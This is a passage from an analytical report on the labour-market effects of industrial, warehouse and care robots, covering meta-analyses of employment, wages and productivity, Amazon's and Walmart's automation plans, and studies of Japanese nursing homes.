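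The percentage also describes gaps between groups, such as graduates and high-school dropouts. It measures little of the gaps between similar people, which Dauth and colleagues consider the main effect of robots in Germany. Two machinists of the same age and schooling can fare very differently if only one of their plants finds a new role for its machinist.

### Job protection, unions and retraining

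Researchers often credit institutions for the milder results in Europe. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that strict Dutch dismissal rules may explain why they found little loss of employment, but they had no country with looser rules for comparison. Bessen and colleagues found that workers left automating firms under the same Dutch law, so the rules may slow departures but don't prevent them.

Dauth and colleagues came closer to testing this. They grouped German counties by the share of workers in a union in 1993, which they treat as a rough sign of how well existing workers are protected. The figures again show the effect per 10,000 manufacturing jobs of one more robot per 1,000 workers.

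| Change in manufacturing jobs | More union members | Fewer union members |
|---|---|---|
| People still at their 1994 plant | +26 | +13 |
| Young entrants | −13 | −42 |
| Total | −26 | −75 |

In counties with stronger unions, plants kept twice as many additional people, and manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs. Dauth and colleagues caution that unions may not be the cause, because the counties may differ in other ways. The margins of error are also wide enough that the two groups may not really differ.

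Young people's estimated loss was less than a third as large in strongly unionised counties, where incumbents were best protected, as elsewhere. This is difficult to reconcile with the explanation usually given. Dauth and colleagues argue that protecting incumbents shifts the loss onto newcomers, which implies that newcomers should have lost most in those counties. Plants there may have been doing better, which would have let them keep their old workers and hire new ones.

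The case for retraining is even less well tested. Bělín recommends it, as do Petrova and colleagues, and the German workers who changed occupation within their plants must have learned their new work somehow. But none of these studies compared workers who received training with similar workers who did not. Petrova and colleagues also warn against protecting jobs that no longer offer any prospects. For example, a rule that every driverless vehicle must carry a human attendant would keep a taxi driver employed but probably not provide a career.

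## Statistical reviews that pool the studies

Studies of regions, firms and workers have found job losses from robots in the United States, gains in Japan and almost no effect in Slovakia, so people can support nearly any view of robots by citing a single study. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect all the estimates they can find on a question, convert them to a common scale and average them. Meta-analyses of employment and wages find that robots have an average effect close to zero, and one of productivity finds a small gain at best.

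### A common scale

One study may report percentage points of employment per robot, and another the percentage growth of firms that bought robots. To compare them, researchers usually convert each estimate to a partial correlation coefficient, r. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely robots and employment move together after allowing for the other factors in the study:

r = t / √(t² + df)

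Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated from them.

Suppose a regional study finds that robots lowered the employment rate by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.2. The t-statistic is −2, and with 400 degrees of freedom the partial correlation, r, is about −0.10. Suppose also that a study of firms finds that robots raised employment by 6%, with a standard error of 2%. The t-statistic is 3, and with 10,000 degrees of freedom r is about 0.03.

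*Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) uses a guideline based on 22,000 such coefficients from earlier meta-analyses. An effect counts as small from 0.07, moderate from 0.17 and large from 0.33. By this standard the 6% gain in the example is negligible, although a manager would be unlikely to see it that way. Its coefficient is low because many other things also made those firms grow or shrink. A coefficient near zero therefore doesn't mean that robots displace nobody. Even the 400,000 American job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to robots are a small share of an economy with well over 100 million jobs.

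### Precision and missing studies

Meta-analysts give more precise estimates more weight. A common weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so halving an estimate's standard error quadruples its weight.

Statistical reviews that pool studies also look for publication bias, the distortion that results when some findings are more likely to be published than others. In an invented example, robots have no effect on jobs, and five teams study the question.

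| Invented study | r | Standard error | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.01 | Yes |
| B | −0.10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | +0.10 | 0.05 | No |
| D | −0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| E | +0.20 | 0.10 | No |

The average of all five studies is zero. But if journals prefer findings of job losses, or researchers think they do, C and E may never be published. The simple average of the other three is −0.10. Weighting changes it to −0.006, because A counts 25 times as much as B and 100 times as much as D.

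The pattern of the published results also shows that something is missing. On a chart with r along the bottom and precision up the side, a full set of estimates forms an upside-down funnel, with imprecise results scattered widely at the bottom and precise ones close together at the top. Without C and E, the lower right of the funnel is empty. Researchers test for this by fitting a line:

r = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

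Without publication bias, β₁ should be near zero. A value beyond 2 in either direction counts as severe bias, and the three published studies give about −2.2. β₀, the estimated effect for a perfectly precise study, is +0.02 here, slightly above the true value of zero, because a straight-line correction can overshoot. Many researchers therefore also calculate an average from only the most precise estimates. A funnel can also be lopsided without publication bias, for example if the smaller studies cover countries where robots really did more harm.

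### Employment: little effect on average, worse in the United States

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) pooled 644 employment estimates from 33 studies. In the working-paper version, the simple average correlation (r) was −0.02. The most precise tenth of the estimates averaged −0.004, and two other corrections gave +0.003 and +0.007. All four figures are far below the threshold for a small effect in size. Funnel tests found no clear publication bias in the employment results.

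The average combines estimates that differ between countries. Estimates for the United States were about 0.10 lower than those for emerging economies and mixed groups of countries, or 0.05 lower when the analysis gave more weight to precise estimates. Estimates for the European Union were almost the same as those for that comparison group.

Studies that did not correct for employers' choices about when to buy robots found better results for jobs, as one would expect if growing firms buy more robots. The estimated effects on jobs tended to be worse in the long run than in the short run. This pattern did not hold in every version of the analysis, but it gives little support to the hope that early losses generally reverse.

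Tier's (2022) master's thesis at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Robotics upon Labour Employment*, reached much the same average. Tier narrowed 521 search results to 32 usable studies and took 2,438 estimates from them, almost four times as many as Guarascio and colleagues took from a similar number of studies. Tier found no clear relationship between robots and employment and no sign of publication bias. The level of analysis, such as regions or industries, seemed to influence the results, but by less than the threshold for a small effect.

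### Wages and the American results

The reviews differ most on wages. Guarascio and colleagues pooled 195 wage estimates from 19 studies and found an average r of −0.03. Several of their tests, but not all, indicated that negative results were more likely to be published. Corrections based on the most precise estimates shrank the effect to about −0.005.

Their results were worse for manufacturing and for middle-skilled workers. In most versions of the analysis, wage estimates for middle-skilled workers were about 0.2 lower, which would be a moderate effect. The difference was only 0.04 when the researchers compared estimates within the same study. Middle-skilled workers probably did fare worse, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

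Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025) pooled far more estimates in *Robots and wages*, with 2,468 from 55 papers. They also found an average effect on wages close to zero, and no economically significant effect for any group of countries or workers they examined. Their review is the better guide to wages because Guarascio and colleagues included wage estimates only from studies that also covered employment.

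Jurkat and colleagues found little publication bias overall, but they found selective reporting of negative results in research on the United States. The published American studies therefore probably exaggerate the typical wage loss. Any particular study could still be right, and a test on wages can't show how much the American job losses are exaggerated.

The earlier version, *Robots and Wages* (2023), gives more detail on why estimates differ. Results were more negative in studies limited to manufacturing, and more positive in studies of other industries or of people who stayed employed in the same sector. Studies of people who stayed in their sector miss the lost pay of those who had to leave.

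*Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024), a second Canterbury review, covers 2,586 estimates from 52 studies and also finds no clear evidence of a sizeable effect. Coupe (2025) cautions in *Is AI really coming for our jobs and wages?* that there may still have been winners and losers.

### Productivity: a small gain and a strong bias

In the task model, robots bring jobs back mainly by making production cheaper, so their effect on employment depends partly on how much they raise productivity. Schneider collected 1,849 estimates of this productivity effect from 85 studies of industrial robots. Of these estimates, 57% show a statistically significant gain and 3% a significant loss.

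The simple average of r was 0.09, a small effect, but weighting the estimates by precision reduced it to 0.01. Most corrections for publication bias left it at 0.01 or less, and all of them kept it below 0.07.

Schneider also estimated that statistically significant losses were almost 20 times less likely to be published than significant gains, and that gains that fell short of significance were almost six times less likely. The first ratio is uncertain, because it was only about six in a second version of the model. The reported results also cluster just above the usual cut-off for significance, which suggests that some researchers chose analyses because they gave significant results.

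Productivity gains were somewhat smaller in more recent data and in manufacturing, where most of the robots are. Schneider takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, since firms automate the easiest tasks first and later robots add less. This would fit so-so automation, in which a robot is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces.

He also offers less pessimistic explanations. Few firms have robots, even in Germany, where 1.55% of all plants and about 8% of manufacturing plants used them in 2018. Displaced workers may move to less productive service jobs, which would offset some of the gain in factories. The benefits may also arrive slowly, as with the steam engine, which took roughly a century to make its largest contribution to growth.

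Firms that buy robots can add jobs even if their productivity rises only slightly. If a firm's output and workforce both grow by 10%, output per worker stays the same.

### The robot industry's case

IFR is much more optimistic in its August 2026 position paper. It argues that automation creates jobs by raising productivity, and cites a net gain of over 10 million jobs in the EU between 1999 and 2010 and a World Economic Forum projection of 78 million additional jobs worldwide by 2030. But the first figure is for automation in general, and IFR presents the second as the combined effect of AI, robotics and digitalisation, so neither isolates the effect of robots.

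IFR's evidence on robots comes partly from studies of plants that adopted them, and these plants usually grow. IFR acknowledges that workers at rival firms may lose jobs and pay, but it does not subtract those losses. It also points out that South Korea, Germany and Japan have many robots and low unemployment. But their populations are ageing, so employers there struggle to find workers. That would keep unemployment low and encourage firms to buy robots, even if the robots created no jobs.

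IFR's claims about growth depend heavily on Graetz and Michaels. It uses their results to credit robots with about 10% of GDP growth in the countries they studied. Schneider cites a re-analysis by Bekhtiar and colleagues, who kept only the industries that make significant use of robots. In that sample, the effect on labour productivity was half as large, and the fall in prices was no longer statistically significant. This weakens IFR's argument considerably, because the productivity effect depends on lower prices.

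IFR calls earlier findings on productivity "predominantly positive". That accurately describes the published estimates, but Schneider's analysis suggests that they are a skewed selection. IFR's reference list includes the wage review he co-wrote but not his productivity review. Schneider wrote the productivity review in a personal capacity, but he works for VDMA, a German association of machinery makers that shares IFR's street address. VDMA's interests are unlikely to explain a result that is unwelcome to machinery makers.

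IFR's statement that robots have no negative net effect on wages across the economy agrees with the reviews, but its broader claim of a "positive impact" on wages does not. IFR concedes that findings from the United States are mixed and that some studies there show displacement.

### Effects that cancel out and machines that are missing

An average effect near zero could mean that robots have little effect on jobs anywhere, or that they eliminate jobs in Michigan and create as many in Japan. Gains and losses can also offset each other within one country, as in Germany, where services gained about as many jobs as manufacturing lost.

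*Labour Markets, Trade and Technological Progress* (Terzidis, Brakman and Ortega-Argiles, 2019) pooled studies of many kinds of technology. According to Tier, it found job gains for firms and industries but displacement within occupations, with mostly negative effects for low-skilled workers and positive ones for high-skilled workers.

Weighting by precision may also give too much weight to workers who already had jobs and too little to beginners who were never hired. The most precise estimates come from very large samples, such as the nearly 900,000 people in Dauth and colleagues' German records. Guarascio and colleagues found that studies that follow individuals report better employment results than other studies. The people in those studies usually had a job when the robots arrived. Guarascio and colleagues also excluded studies of how foreign robots affect domestic jobs, so their average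 leaves out losses in countries such as Mexico and Colombia.

Pooling many studies reduces random errors, but not errors the studies have in common. In Tier's sample, 84.5% of the estimates rely on IFR's robot data, in which a robot installed in 1993 counts the same as one installed in 2021. Many researchers also copied Acemoglu and Restrepo's instrumental variable, robot adoption in other countries. If that instrument is flawed, dozens of estimates could be wrong in the same direction. The reviews also draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

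Almost all of this research concerns industrial robots. Schneider excluded studies whose measure of automation included service robots, and Guarascio and colleagues, whose search ended with articles from 2022, list service robots as a subject for future research. The averages are therefore poor evidence about how driverless taxis or cleaning robots affect jobs. To learn that, researchers have to study workplaces that already use them.

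## Warehouse robots: headcount and the content of jobs

Transport and logistics is the largest market for professional service robots, and Amazon is the best-known customer. The company has more than a million robots, and its workforce grew quickly while it installed them. The evidence on how these robots affected jobs is weaker than the evidence for factory robots. It consists mainly of company figures, leaked documents and reporters' site visits, none of which compares a robotic warehouse with a similar one that has no robots.

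### One order through a robotic warehouse

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks the aisles to collect the goods on a list. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots bring the shelves to the picker. Workers called stowers put newly arrived goods into mobile shelving units called pods. When a customer orders something, a low, flat robot drives under the right pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation. At a site in Wilmington, Delaware, these robots still drive over codes on the floor, as Kiva's did, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*.

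A person at the workstation finds the item, takes it out and scans it. According to BTW Media, this is harder to automate than moving parcels because the item may be soft, reflective or fragile, and it sits on a packed shelf. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm with a sense of touch, can do some of the picking and stowing. Del Rey (2025) reports in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that in late 2025 Vulcan was working at only a couple of sites and handled only the top and bottom shelves.

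Packing varies from site to site. In Wilmington, people pack the boxes by hand and a machine adds the shipping label. A site in Kent, Washington, uses automated packaging machines. *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) lists them among the equipment that lets the site handle a million items a day. Amazon began automating packing years ago. A 2019 Reuters report, carried by Business Standard as *Amazon introduces new machines that pack orders and replace jobs*, describes machines that scan goods on a conveyor and build a box around each one within seconds, a job that thousands of Amazon workers did at the time.

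Machines do most of the work after packing. Two robotic arms, Robin and Cardinal, lift parcels of up to 50 pounds (23 kg), and a mobile robot called Proteus moves carts, according to ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots*. People still load the lorries, because the job requires fitting parcels of different sizes together without wasting space.

The lorry takes the parcels to a delivery station, the last stop before the customer. These stations remain mostly manual. GeekWire describes workers sorting parcels by hand and bagging them for the drivers. Amazon has a project called Tetromino to automate the stations fully. The company says the figures and timeline in a leaked plan are out of date, but it doesn't deny that the project exists, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Wants Robots to Replace Your Delivery Driver*.

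By late 2026, machines did nearly all the fetching at robotic sites and much of the sorting. They shared the packing with people and had only begun to pick and stow. Some attempts have failed. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). Four months later it added a note to the article saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

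### Robots and employees over time

Amazon had over 100,000 robots in September 2017, according to Slashdot's *As Robots Move Into Amazon's Warehouses, What's Happening To Its Human Workers?*. The millionth went to a site in Japan in June 2025. By October 2026 the company employed almost 1.6 million people worldwide, according to the Polish report *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (Spider's Web, 2026). In *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, Koetsier (2026) thinks Amazon may have reached 1.5 million robots, which would be nearly one per employee.

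Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million, while its use of robots also grew. Most manufacturers that bought robots also added jobs. But online shopping was booming, so Amazon would have hired many people even without robots. The totals also leave out jobs at the shops and warehouses that lost customers to Amazon.

The average Amazon warehouse employs fewer people than at any time in 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Del Rey cites. But Amazon has opened many small delivery stations, which need fewer people, so the average could fall even if the large warehouses kept all their staff.

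### The plan to avoid 600,000 hires

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about automation, in an article that Picciano reproduces in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Executives told the board that they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing until 2033, although they expected to sell twice as many products by then. The Times put the number of avoided hires at more than 600,000. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

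Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. A spokesperson quoted by RetailWire said the documents "don't represent our overall hiring strategy". Amazon also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but would not say how many of those jobs were permanent. Udit Madan, who runs its worldwide operations, said the company uses savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, for example at new delivery depots in rural areas.

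The reply is only partly convincing. A single team may well have exaggerated what its robots would achieve, but executives had presented the goal of keeping the workforce flat to the board, and the directors had pressed them to do more with less. Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, also became more cautious. Before the leak, he told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 employees would have at least as many in the future. Shortly after the leak, he declined to guarantee that the robots would not eliminate any jobs, according to PoliticsHome.

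The 600,000 figure refers to jobs that Amazon would never create; the company had no plan to dismiss that many people. It also depends on the assumption that Amazon would sell just as much without the robots. Without the savings they bring, prices might be higher and deliveries slower, so Amazon would probably sell less and need fewer people than projected. The sales forecast alone doesn't explain the figure. If staff had to grow in line with sales, doubling sales would take another 1.2 million people, so the 600,000 must cover only part of the workforce or allow for other savings.

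Acemoglu told the Times that Amazon would become "a net job destroyer" if the plans worked out. The plans would keep Amazon's own workforce flat, so this would be true only if its rivals lost jobs. He expects other companies to copy Amazon once it has found out how to automate profitably.

### How a warehouse shrinks without layoffs

A warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, shows how the plan would work at one site. It had about 4,000 workers in 2025, and Amazon was converting it to a robotic design. An internal analysis projected that it would then process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people. Handling that volume without the robots would take about 4,400 workers, so the conversion would reduce the number of workers needed by up to 1,600, including about 400 whom Amazon would otherwise have hired.

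Amazon planned no layoffs there and expected people to leave on their own. Suppose half the workforce leaves each year (an invented figure).

| Stone Mountain, with invented turnover | Usual year | Year of the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Workers who leave | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Workers hired | 2,000 | 800 |
| Workers at the end | 4,000 | 2,800 |

The site loses 30% of its jobs in a year without dismissing anyone, and afterwards it needs to hire 1,400 people a year instead of 2,000. If only 5% of workers left each year, the same reduction would take about seven years even with no hiring. High turnover therefore lets an employer automate quickly without layoffs. It also gives the employer a reason to automate, because new people constantly have to be found and trained.

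The people who lose out are mostly those who would have been hired, and they don't appear in counts of layoffs. The Times interviewed a 28-year-old man who lived near the warehouse and had passed the first screening for a job. He checked Amazon's hiring website constantly but had not seen an opening at the site for five months, and he didn't know about the plan to shrink it. Amazon's warehouse workers are about three times as likely to be Black as the typical American worker, so a fall in hiring would affect Black job seekers disproportionately.

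The documents also suggested that Stone Mountain would depend more on temporary staff after the conversion. Amazon said the final headcount could change and some converted sites would employ more people than before.

### Tracy: monitoring, fault-clearing and more staff

*Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports in Swedish on Business Insider's 2026 visit to an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots carry goods, sort parcels and move carts. The manager, Mohammed Khan, estimated that one Robin arm does the work of two to seven people who used to sort by hand. Employees now monitor the robots, clear jams and check that goods are handled correctly. They also deal with damaged or mislabelled items, and some have gone on to technical training.

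Amazon says its Tracy warehouse grew from about 1,000 employees when it opened in 2023 to more than 3,000, and attributes the increase to demand. New warehouses normally add staff as they fill up, so this growth is weak evidence of how robots affect headcount. Amazon also says its newer, more automated sites are about 25% more productive. If that means output per worker, an older site would need about 3,750 people to do the work of 3,000 at Tracy. Tracy could therefore triple its workforce and still employ about 750 fewer people than an older design would need for the same output.

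Khan said he couldn't predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own (IBTimes UK, *'Who Knows?'*, 2026).

Some of this work with robots dates back to at least 2017, when the New York Times described a 21-year-old Amazon worker who had stacked 25-pound bins until a robotic arm took over the task. She then looked after several robots at a time, fixing problems and making sure they had bins to load. People still have to deal with faults. Fortune (2024) reports that journalists touring an Amazon warehouse near Nashville that year had to wait while staff dealt with a problem.

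For pickers who stay at a workstation, the job has become less varied. They no longer walk for miles, but they lose the short breaks that walking gave them, because the next pod is already on its way. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, told Ars Technica that the robots can now "dictate the pace of work" (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*). *A Sober Look at Amazon’s Automation Drive* (2025), a left-wing critique in Jacobin, predicts more surveillance and discipline at Amazon but no collapse in employment.

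### Technicians and their pay

The warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, is Amazon's template for about 40 others by the end of 2027, and it offers the clearest count of technical jobs. Picciano gives these figures from the Times report:

| Shreveport, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Robots | about 1,000 |
| Employees | about 2,000 |
| Robotics technicians | more than 160 |
| Technicians' minimum pay | $24.45 an hour |
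| Starting pay for regular hourly workers | $19.50 an hour |

Technicians earn at least 25% more, or about $10,300 a year for a full-time worker, but they make up only about 8% of the staff, or 160 of 2,000 people. According to the documents, the site employed a quarter fewer people in its first year than it would have without automation. If 2,000 is three-quarters of the original need, the robots removed a net total of about 670 jobs, roughly four for every technician. Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026.

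Pickers can become technicians, but few have done so through Amazon's apprenticeship in mechatronics, which combines mechanics and electronics. Almost 5,000 people went through it between 2019 and 2025, about 0.4% of Amazon's US workforce. Amazon expects to need more technicians, and one of its engineering directors says in a company article that the number could triple. Even then, most warehouse workers would be in other jobs. At Shreveport's ratio, Amazon would have to add four or five technicians for each one it has now to offset the jobs removed.

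### Walmart's difficulties

Walmart has tried to automate its warehouses for about a decade and still relies on more than 140,000 people to run them. Nassauer (2026) describes the problems in the Wall Street Journal article *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle*. One of the hardest tasks is "breakpack", taking items out of a cardboard box to send them out individually. Walmart's usual boxes are too big for the automated systems. The small robots that move goods break down too often, and the systems can't take some bulky products, such as large bags of dog food.

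At one California warehouse, robotic arms struggled with large frozen turkeys before Thanksgiving. Walmart asked the supplier for sturdier boxes and used nearby warehouses to help fill the orders, according to *Walmart's Robots Are Struggling With Jobs Humans Do Easily* (Terzo, 2026). Exposure scores based on a worker's tasks don't account for such changes, which the company had to make outside the building to suit the robots.

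Sources at Walmart told the Journal that the company now spends more on mechanical and electrical engineers at automated warehouses than on pay for less-skilled warehouse jobs, according to ynet's Hebrew summary, *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026). If these costs last, this would be close to so-so automation. But they may fall once the systems are running, since Walmart has to keep the warehouses operating while it converts them.

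Walmart has kept automating despite this. By February 2026, it had automated half the volume of its US e-commerce fulfilment centres, and 60% of its stores received goods from automated warehouses (Retail Brew, *Walmart’s investment in automation is set to peak in the coming year*, 2026). That was only slightly below the 65% it had set in 2023 as its target for early 2026 (Axios, *Walmart defines timeline for automation push*, 2023). Three weeks after the Journal's report, it committed about $6 billion more to systems from the robotics company Symbotic (EconoTimes, *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement*, 2026) for 25 regional distribution centres (Peachey, *Walmart commits US$6bn to warehouse automation*, 2026).

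Other retailers have done worse. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities* that the supermarket chain Kroger wrote off $2.6 billion after its automated fulfilment network failed to pay off.

Walmart's executives expect fewer floor jobs in the long run, and they expect most of the remaining jobs to involve managing and maintaining equipment. Like Amazon, they expect turnover to make layoffs unnecessary. They also say that higher sales could keep staffing near its present level.

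### Local jobs and wages

Neither company totals nor regional comparisons of factory robots can show whether a town gains or loses when its warehouse automates. A 2019 report co-written by the labour researcher Beth Gutelius found that new warehouse technology could contribute to stagnant wages and higher turnover, because software can monitor workers closely and manage their every move, according to Fortune (2019). The finding about pay is a reasoned expectation and was not measured around particular sites.

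Amazon is converting warehouses at different times, which would allow a better test. Researchers could compare employment and pay near the first converted sites with those near similar sites not yet converted. They would need to count temporary workers and unsuccessful applicants, because Amazon's plans suggest that these groups would be affected first.

### Which warehouse tasks have changed for good

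The table applies the three conditions for irrevocable change to Amazon's robotic sites in late 2026. The judgments are this report's own.

| Task | People have stopped doing it | Workplace rebuilt | Beginners no longer hired for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking the aisles to fetch goods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting packed parcels at the newest sites | Mostly | Yes | Probably |
| Packing | In part | In part | No |
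| Picking and stowing at a workstation | No | Yes | No |
| Loading lorries | No | No | No |
| Sorting at delivery stations | No | No | No |

Only fetching clearly meets the definition. According to Fast Company, few people except technicians may enter one of the robot floors at RDU1, an Amazon warehouse. To bring back walking pickers, Amazon would have to replace the pods with fixed shelves and lay out aisles for people. The building's layout is the main obstacle, since a new worker could learn the old job quickly. Beginners can still get a job at such a warehouse, but they start at a workstation.

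Picking and stowing matter more for employment because they are two of the most common jobs in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon has already rebuilt the workplace for these tasks, and its Vulcan robot uses the same pods as the human pickers. If Vulcan learns to handle the middle shelves reliably and cheaply, Amazon could replace pickers without redesigning the building again. It could switch back fairly easily at first, but the change would become hard to reverse if Amazon removed the human workstations and stopped hiring pickers. That would close the main way into warehouse work for people without technical qualifications.

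## Service robots in care homes and on dairy farms

Care work involves a wider mix of tasks than warehouse picking. A picker in a traditional warehouse spends much of the day fetching goods, so a robot that fetches can take over most of the job. A care worker in a nursing home, however, may within an hour lift one resident out of bed, help another to eat and calm a third who has dementia. A machine that does one of these tasks leaves the others to people. Residents are also present while the machine works, and they may dislike it or fall while using it.

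Most of the research comes from Japan, which has a shortage of care workers. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official estimates that the shortage will reach 570,000 by 2040. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage, and about one in seven of those who quit gave back pain as the reason. According to *An Integrated Analysis of Factors Influencing Acceptance of Care Robots*, South Korea will need 990,000 more care workers by 2043 to maintain current care ratios, but supply should peak at just over 800,000 in the 2030s.

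Japanese nursing homes can hardly create jobs by cutting prices and taking more residents, because the government sets their prices and the homes that offer permanent care are already about 97% full. Robots could therefore reduce employment more easily there than in a factory. But if a home can't fill its staff vacancies, a robot may do work that nobody was available to do, or make the job bearable enough for people to stay.

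### What counts as a care robot

Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses information, makes decisions and acts physically. In practice the category is broad enough to include monitoring robots, the most common type, which are typically cameras or bed sensor pads that alert staff when a resident gets up or falls. A bed pad would not count as a robot under ISO's definition.

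Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 homes, 26% of which had at least one robot in 2017. About 15% had monitoring robots, 8% had transfer robots, which help staff lift residents, and 5% had mobility robots, which help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet. The results for "robots" therefore largely describe sensors, and are a poor guide to how a machine that could lift and wash people would affect employment.

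Care homes that have robots also don't always use them. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites a finding that about half of the Japanese facilities with such equipment did not seem to use it effectively, so some of the adopters in these studies may have equipment, such as a lifting suit, that they don't use. Tosaka, Funada and Goto found robots at 27% of 4,688 residential care providers, and the adopters tended to be larger, with younger staff and more digital equipment. As with factories, such differences can distort a simple comparison between adopters and non-adopters.

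### The same homes in 2020 and 2022

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). They asked which robots each home had, which tasks the robots did and how many people worked there. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee*, 265 homes answered both times.

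Homes with more robots employed slightly more people. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that having 10% more robots was associated with having 0.24% more staff. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people. Fewer workers quit as homes added robots. Most of this drop was among non-regular workers, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time.

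When a home adopted transfer robots, robots did a larger share of the lifting. Lee and colleagues conclude that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks. Homes where robots did more of the work also employed more caregivers.

Residents seem to have benefited as well. Homes with more robots restrained residents less often. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports that pressure ulcers, which bedridden people develop when nobody turns them often enough, declined by 26%, and falls at night by 7%. However, homes that used mobility robots had more falls, probably because frail people tried to move around more.

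These results are correlations. Monitoring and transfer robots were also associated with more residents and longer waiting lists, so some homes may have hired staff and bought robots because they were expanding. The pandemic also began between the two surveys and disrupted both staffing and care. Although total staff rose, ITIF reports a 3% fall in full-time care workers.

### Regional subsidies and 28% more care workers

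Eggleston and colleagues tried to get closer to a causal estimate by using robot subsidies as an instrumental variable. From 2015, Japan's central government gave its 47 prefectures money to improve long-term care, and some spent part of it on robots. They typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot in 2017. The number of robots that prefectures planned to subsidise ranged from none to more than one per nursing home, with an average of 0.21.

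The researchers compared homes in prefectures with more generous plans to homes in prefectures with less generous ones. The table shows their results next to a simple comparison of homes with and without robots, which is adjusted for residents' needs, other equipment and local conditions. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Difference at homes with robots, 2017 | Simple comparison | Subsidy estimate |
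|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +28%* |
| Nurses | +7%* | +39%* |
| All staff | +6% | +26%* |
| Regular care workers | +3% | −8% |
| Non-regular care workers | +8% | about double* |

The average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them non-regular. Doubling those 12 would account for the whole 28% increase. All the additional jobs, including those for nurses, were non-regular.

The subsidy estimates are several times larger than the staffing gaps of 3% to 8% in the simple comparison. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes short of staff were more likely to buy robots. If so, the simple comparison makes robots look less helpful than they are, because the homes with robots were shorter of staff to begin with. Benmelech and Zator found that German manufacturers also bought robots when they had trouble hiring.

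This explanation is plausible, but something other than robots could also have produced the 28% estimate. A plan for one more subsidised robot per home raised a home's chance of having robots by about 43 percentage points. In a prefecture with an average plan, 0.21 robots per home, the share of homes with robots would be about 9 percentage points higher than in a prefecture with no plan. The method divides the difference in staffing by this difference in adoption, so homes in the first prefecture would need only about 2.5% more care workers to produce the estimate (2.5% / 0.09 ≈ 28%). The result would be the same if something else had raised staffing by 2.5% in the prefectures with larger plans.

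The design therefore assumes that the subsidy plans affected staffing only through robots, and that the prefectures would otherwise have had similar staffing after adjusting for measured differences. This has some support, because prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets and populations beforehand, and the researchers adjusted for whether a prefecture also subsidised recruitment or better facilities. But the robot money came from a general fund for improving care, and a prefecture that was quick to subsidise robots may also have been better at helping homes find staff, in ways that a yes-or-no measure of other subsidies would miss. The survey also drew a different sample of homes each year, so the researchers could not check whether homes with robots had fewer staff before they bought them.

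The size of the effect is also hard to believe. For an average home, 26% more staff means about 20 extra people, yet the home has few empty beds and Eggleston and colleagues found no significant effect on revenue growth. It is hard to see how a few bed sensors could lead a home to hire 20 people, or how it would pay them all for substantial hours. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* describes the design as isolating the causal effect with confidence, but the paper itself recommends further research on cause and effect.

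### Non-regular contracts and nurses' pay

Regular employees in Japan have open-ended contracts and usually work full-time for a monthly wage. Non-regular employees are on temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two people who each work half the hours, its headcount rises but residents get no more care. The survey did not record hours, so Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total working time may not have changed.

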